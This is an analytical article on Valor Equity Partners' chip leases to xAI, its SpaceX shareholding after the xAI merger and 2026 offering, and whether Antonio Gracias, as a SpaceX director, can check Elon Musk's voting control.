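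The presence of outside lenders offers only limited reassurance that the rent is fair to xAI. Apollo had good reason to check that the rent would cover the notes, but no reason to object if xAI was paying too much, because a higher rent makes the lenders safer. The two sides did have separate law firms, with Sullivan & Cromwell acting for xAI and Proskauer Rose for VCI. In the press release, Gracias called VCI "an extension of our continued service as a firm to xAI". But VCI is also an investment product, and the rent that benefits its investors is a cost to xAI.

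The lease prices are better evidence of whether the terms favored Valor. The October lease cost xAI about as much as secured debt from outside investors, but Valor also keeps chips worth billions of dollars. The January lease was cheaper, when xAI was about to join a stronger company. Neither rate looks overly generous to Valor, but we can't be sure without an estimate of the chips' resale value.

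The April lease is harder to judge and to defend. In March, SpaceX had borrowed $20 billion from banks without collateral, at an effective rate of 4.58%. It used most of the money to repay older debts of X and xAI, including the 12.5% notes, incurring $1.16 billion in early-repayment penalties. Seven weeks later, CTC signed another five-year lease with Valor. The bank loan had a floating rate and was due in September 2027 unless extended, so it could not replace a five-year lease with fixed payments. SpaceX may also have wanted to keep its other borrowing capacity free before the listing. But by April it had cheaper credit than xAI had ever had. SpaceX has not published the price of the chips in that lease, and without that figure readers can't work out what Valor charged.

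## Ownership records and charter terms: Valor's stake and Musk's control

By the time xAI's subsidiary signed the third lease in April 2026, Valor was also one of the largest shareholders in SpaceX, which guaranteed the rent. Valor had bought most of its SpaceX shares since 2008 and received the rest through its stake in xAI, which SpaceX bought on February 2, 2026.

### The terms of the merger

The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. A Forbes article, republished in Chinese by 虎嗅网 as *SpaceX IPO定价每股135美元 马斯克距万亿富豪仅一步之遥* (2026), used the same total of $1.25 trillion. xAI's shareholders received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. At xAI's Series E price of $75.46, that ratio implies a SpaceX price of about $527 per share.

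SpaceX split its shares five-for-one in May, which raised the ratio to 0.7165 SpaceX shares per xAI share. At the June offering price of $135, one old xAI share was worth about $97. Series E investors were up 28% in about five months, and Series B investors, who had paid $11.97 a share, had eight times their money.

Through both mergers, each X share held by investors in Musk's Twitter purchase became 2.776 xAI shares and then almost exactly two SpaceX shares. Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Backers’ Patience Repaid With $100 Billion SpaceX Stake* (2026) put their return at nearly 200% on an investment many had written off as a mistake.

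### What Valor holds

As of May 1, 2026, 30 Valor entities held 503,414,530 SpaceX shares, all of them Class A. The size of that stake depends on what it is compared with:

| Valor's shares as a percentage of | Before the offering | After the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 7.3% | 6.7% |
| All shares | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| All votes | 0.80% | 0.79% |

Reporters mixed these measures up. On May 20, Bloomberg Law's *Musk Ally Gracias Stands to Make Billions Off SpaceX IPO* (2026) gave Gracias a 7.3% stake in SpaceX, and the next day Bloomberg Law changed it to a 4% economic stake. Roytburg still described the holding as 7.3% of the company several days later. Her dollar figures are also inconsistent. She valued the stake at about $90 billion if SpaceX was worth $1.75 trillion and at more than $140 billion if it was worth $2 trillion, but a 14% rise in the company's value cannot raise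 a fixed stake's value by more than half.

At $135 a share, Valor's holding was worth $68 billion. Herald Corp, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives the same value and correctly describes the stake as 6.7% of Class A shares. Schleifer reports a stake of 3.7% of the company, worth $65 billion. The percentage is probably lower because the total includes shares that employees and executives could still acquire through options.

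These figures do not measure Gracias's personal wealth. SpaceX lists him as the possible beneficial owner, meaning he may have the power to vote or sell the shares. He disclaims ownership beyond his own financial interest in them. He would receive about a tenth of the profit on the fund terms he described under oath. The total cost of the shares is uncertain, but it has little effect on the amount he would receive. Vested Finance's *SpaceX Made Valor Nearly $100 Billion*, a post on an investment platform's forum, puts the cost at roughly $5.8 billion. At the offering price, the profit would then be about $62 billion, of which Gracias would receive about $6 billion, plus the return on his own money in the funds. This is a rough estimate because some of the 30 entities may have different terms.

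### The part that came from xAI

Matching holdings to share prices identifies four Valor entities as buyers of xAI stock. One of them, VSV II XAI Holdings, also has xAI in its name. Together the four hold 10.9 million SpaceX shares, or 2.2% of Valor's position. At $135 a share, those shares were worth about $1.47 billion, compared with an implied cost of $1 billion.

The same method can show which entities bought SpaceX stock directly. SpaceX sets the exercise price of its employees' options at the estimated market value of its shares, and it has published several of those prices. Four Valor holdings come to round sums at them:

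| Valor entity | SpaceX shares | SpaceX share value | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV Consortio F | 5,154,650 | $19.40 (2024) | $100 million |
| KVSX I | 3,648,645 | $37.00 (May 2025) | $135 million |
| VX Holdings | 1,081,080 | $37.00 (May 2025) | $40 million |
| Valor VII Space Holdings | 1,179,245 | $42.40 (October 2025) | $50 million |

VX Holdings is a useful warning about names. It sounds like a vehicle for X, but its holding fits a purchase of SpaceX shares.

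Valor's sixth flagship fund, which invested in xAI in 2024, holds 34 million SpaceX shares through three entities. VG 1.0 and VGX 1.0, whose holdings don't match any single price, hold another 48 million. If all these shares had come from xAI, xAI would account for about 18% of Valor's position. The true figure is probably much lower, since the sixth fund could have bought SpaceX stock too. Most of Valor's gain therefore comes from SpaceX stock it bought directly.

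### Gracias on both sides of the deal

Gracias was a director of SpaceX when it bought xAI, and Valor's clients owned shares in both companies. It is unclear whether he recused himself from the board's decision, and the same is true of the leases. Six of SpaceX's eight current directors, including Gracias and Musk, had joined the board years earlier. The other two, Ira Ehrenpreis and Randy Glein, joined in February 2026, the month the merger took effect.

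It would be natural to suspect Gracias of wanting SpaceX to pay a high price for xAI. Valor's holdings suggest the opposite incentive. If only the 10.9 million identified shares came from xAI, Valor's clients owned about 0.5% of xAI and 4.8% of SpaceX before the merger. Their share of the combined company was then:

(4.8% × $1,000 billion + 0.5% × $250 billion) ÷ $1,250 billion ≈ 3.9%

If the deal had valued xAI at $200 billion, they would have had 4.1%. A higher price for xAI meant that SpaceX issued more shares to xAI's owners, and Valor's clients had mostly owned SpaceX shares before the deal. The two percentages would be roughly equal only if all the shares of uncertain origin had come from xAI.

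That is true of Valor's clients as a group, but those who had invested only in an xAI vehicle gained from a high price. Valor also had reason to want the merger at almost any price, because it meant a stronger company backed xAI's rent payments. Musk's conflict of interest was much larger, since he controlled both companies.

### Shares passed on to Valor's clients

In September 2026, Valor transferred 8.5% of its SpaceX holding to its own investors. 24matins' *SpaceX évite un afflux massif d’actions sur le marché* (2026) reports, based on a securities filing, that Valor kept more than 460 million shares, which is consistent with a transfer of about 43 million.

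The published value of the transfer, $8.5 billion, is probably too high, perhaps because someone confused 8.5% with $8.5 billion. It would require a price of about $199 a share. A month earlier, *Elon Musk's SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO* (Chowdhury, 2026) had put Musk's stake at 48.4% of the company, which implies a price of a little over $140 a share. At that price, the transferred shares were worth about $6 billion.

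A fund can return money to its clients by selling shares and paying out the cash, or by giving them the shares. Giving them the shares can have tax advantages for the clients and avoids a single very large sale, though each client can still choose to sell. The transfer also moved votes away from Gracias, but Valor's share of the votes fell only from 0.79% to about 0.73%.

Vy Capital, a Dubai firm that also invested in xAI's Series B and Series C, owns about 3.4% of SpaceX, worth roughly $40 billion, according to a Financial Times report that Stanciuc (2026) relays in *Elon Musk's quietest investor has built a $40B SpaceX stake*. The 3.4% is probably a share of Class A stock, which implies a share price of about $157 and makes Vy's stake a little over half the size of Valor's. If it were 3.4% of all shares, the implied price would be only about $90, and Vy would have held more than 5% of Class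 A. SpaceX had to list every holder above that level in its registration document, and Vy isn't there.

Vy has also backed Neuralink, The Boring Company and the Twitter purchase, but none of SpaceX's directors comes from the firm. Investing repeatedly in Musk's companies therefore does not guarantee a seat on SpaceX's board.

### Musk's votes

SpaceX calculated that Musk had 82.4% of the votes after the offering. The same document also gives a figure of 84.4%, which is higher mainly because it includes options he could exercise within 60 days. Almost all of his votes come from his Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. According to the 虎嗅网 article, Forbes puts his economic stake at 38%, including options but excluding shares he has yet to earn.

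SpaceX has given Musk 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which he can vote now but will keep only if the company meets certain targets. For one billion of them, the targets are a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people and a set market value for SpaceX. The restricted shares carry about 20% of all votes, and Musk would still have 78% without them.

After the merger, SpaceX issued the other 302 million restricted shares to replace a performance award that Musk had received from xAI. The original award would have given him Class A shares as he met each target. The replacement shares were Class B, and he could vote them immediately. That change alone gave Musk about six times as many votes as Valor has.

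SpaceX's charter adds protections that don't depend on his overall majority:

- Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up. On a board of eight, 51% is 4.08, so they elect five.
- Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive.
- Changes to the rights of Class B shares, and certain mergers and sales, need the approval of Class B holders.
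- SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain permitted entities.

After the offering, Musk held 91.6% of Class B. The remaining three directors face a vote of all shareholders, which he also controls.

Musk could sell most of his stake and still control the board, because Class B holders elect five of the eight directors. Class B shares generally become Class A when their owner sells them, so his sales would reduce the number of Class B shares. Other holders own about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them, Musk would need only slightly more than 477 million, less than 4% of the company, to elect those five directors. Valor held more shares than that at the offering, but they were Class A shares, which have no vote on those five seats.

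### Whether Valor's money preserved Musk's control

xAI raised about $40 billion by selling shares, and Musk still controlled it when SpaceX bought it. SpaceX accounts for the xAI merger, like the earlier X merger, as a deal between companies under common control, which requires the same person to have controlled both sides beforehand. SpaceX has therefore restated its past results as if xAI and X had already belonged to it.

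Investors in the later rounds, including Valor, had fewer votes per share than those in the Series A. Investors in preferred stock often also negotiate vetoes, for example over the sale of the company, which a count of votes would not show. But under American accounting rules, a majority of votes generally doesn't amount to control if other investors can block ordinary business decisions, so xAI's outside investors probably had no veto that broad.

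There is also no sign that Valor had a seat on xAI's board. SpaceX's biography of Gracias lists his directorships at several private companies, including Neuralink and The Boring Company, but not xAI. The contractual rights that SpaceX discloses for Valor come from a 2020 agreement among SpaceX's own investors and concern share sales rather than governance. Together with other investors, Valor can ask SpaceX to register shares for public sale.

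Valor's money helped Musk keep control in the sense that Valor, like every other investor, accepted these terms. Musk could very probably have done without Valor's equity. The firm's identifiable purchases of xAI stock total about $1 billion, or 2.5% of what xAI raised, and by the last round investors wanted more shares than xAI had planned to sell.

The chip leases were a larger contribution, and they carry no votes. xAI could have raised the estimated $16 billion cost of the chips by selling more Series E stock, which would have given the buyers only about 6% of the company. The leases spared Musk and the other shareholders that dilution, but he would have kept control without them.

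Under the charter, Musk's ten-vote stock lets him keep control of SpaceX without Gracias's votes. If every share had one vote, Musk would have about 46% of the votes after the offering (about 40% excluding shares he has yet to earn). Adding Valor's 3.8% to the 46% would carry him just past half, giving Gracias real bargaining power.

### Whether Gracias can restrain Musk

Gracias has a strong reason to object if Musk damages SpaceX, because his firm manages a $68 billion holding in the company. He also has duties to SpaceX as a director and to Valor's clients as their manager. Musk has known him for about 25 years, so he may listen to Gracias in private when he would ignore a stranger.

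Formally, however, Gracias depends on Musk for his position. He holds one of the five Class B seats, and Musk can vote him out at any time, with or without cause. Valor's Class A shares carry no vote on his removal. If Gracias opposed Musk and lost the seat, Valor would keep its shares but would no longer be represented on the board.

Gracias also sits on the compensation and nominating committee, which handles executives' pay, including Musk's, and recommends candidates for the board. If a director were going to restrain Musk, it would show in this committee's decisions. Stock exchange rules normally require every member of such a committee to be independent, but SpaceX uses an exemption for companies that one person controls. Gracias is the only one of the three members SpaceX doesn't classify as independent.

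A Delaware court has examined Gracias in a similar role. In January 2024, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick struck down Musk's 2018 Tesla pay package, worth about $56 billion. She found that Musk had effectively controlled Tesla for the purposes of the award, and that the directors who were supposed to bargain with him were too close to him. Gracias was on the compensation committee at the time, and she pointed to his long business relationship with Musk and their families' vacations together. Ehrenpreis chaired that committee and now chairs SpaceX's compensation committee.

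The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package in December 2025 and awarded $1 in nominal damages. It held that canceling the whole award was the wrong remedy because it left him unpaid for years of work. The court did not overturn the findings about the directors' ties, so the reversal matters much less for judging Gracias's independence than for Musk's pay.

Gracias's own testimony supports those findings. Schleifer reports that Gracias agreed in a deposition that he had built dynastic or generational wealth because of Musk. He also testified that the two men usually talked about business when they socialized. Those conversations could give him more influence than a formal vote would. If he had a serious break with Musk, he would lose a friend as well as a source of investments.

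SpaceX's shareholders would find it harder to bring a case like the one in Delaware. The company reincorporated in Texas in 2024, and Roytburg notes that its shareholders must now take disputes to arbitration.

The policy SpaceX adopted at its listing requires the audit committee to review insider deals and bars members from voting on their own. Gracias isn't on that committee, so other directors would have to approve any new lease with Valor. But the policy came too late to cover the merger or the existing leases. It also treats executives' pay as approved in advance, and Musk's next award would go to a different committee, on which Gracias sits.

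The board's recent record offers little evidence that Gracias restrains Musk. In January 2026, while Gracias was a member, it granted Musk the billion restricted shares, which carry about 16% of all votes. How Gracias voted is not public, and he may have argued for tougher conditions. Musk attributes his friend's stake in SpaceX to "absolute support".
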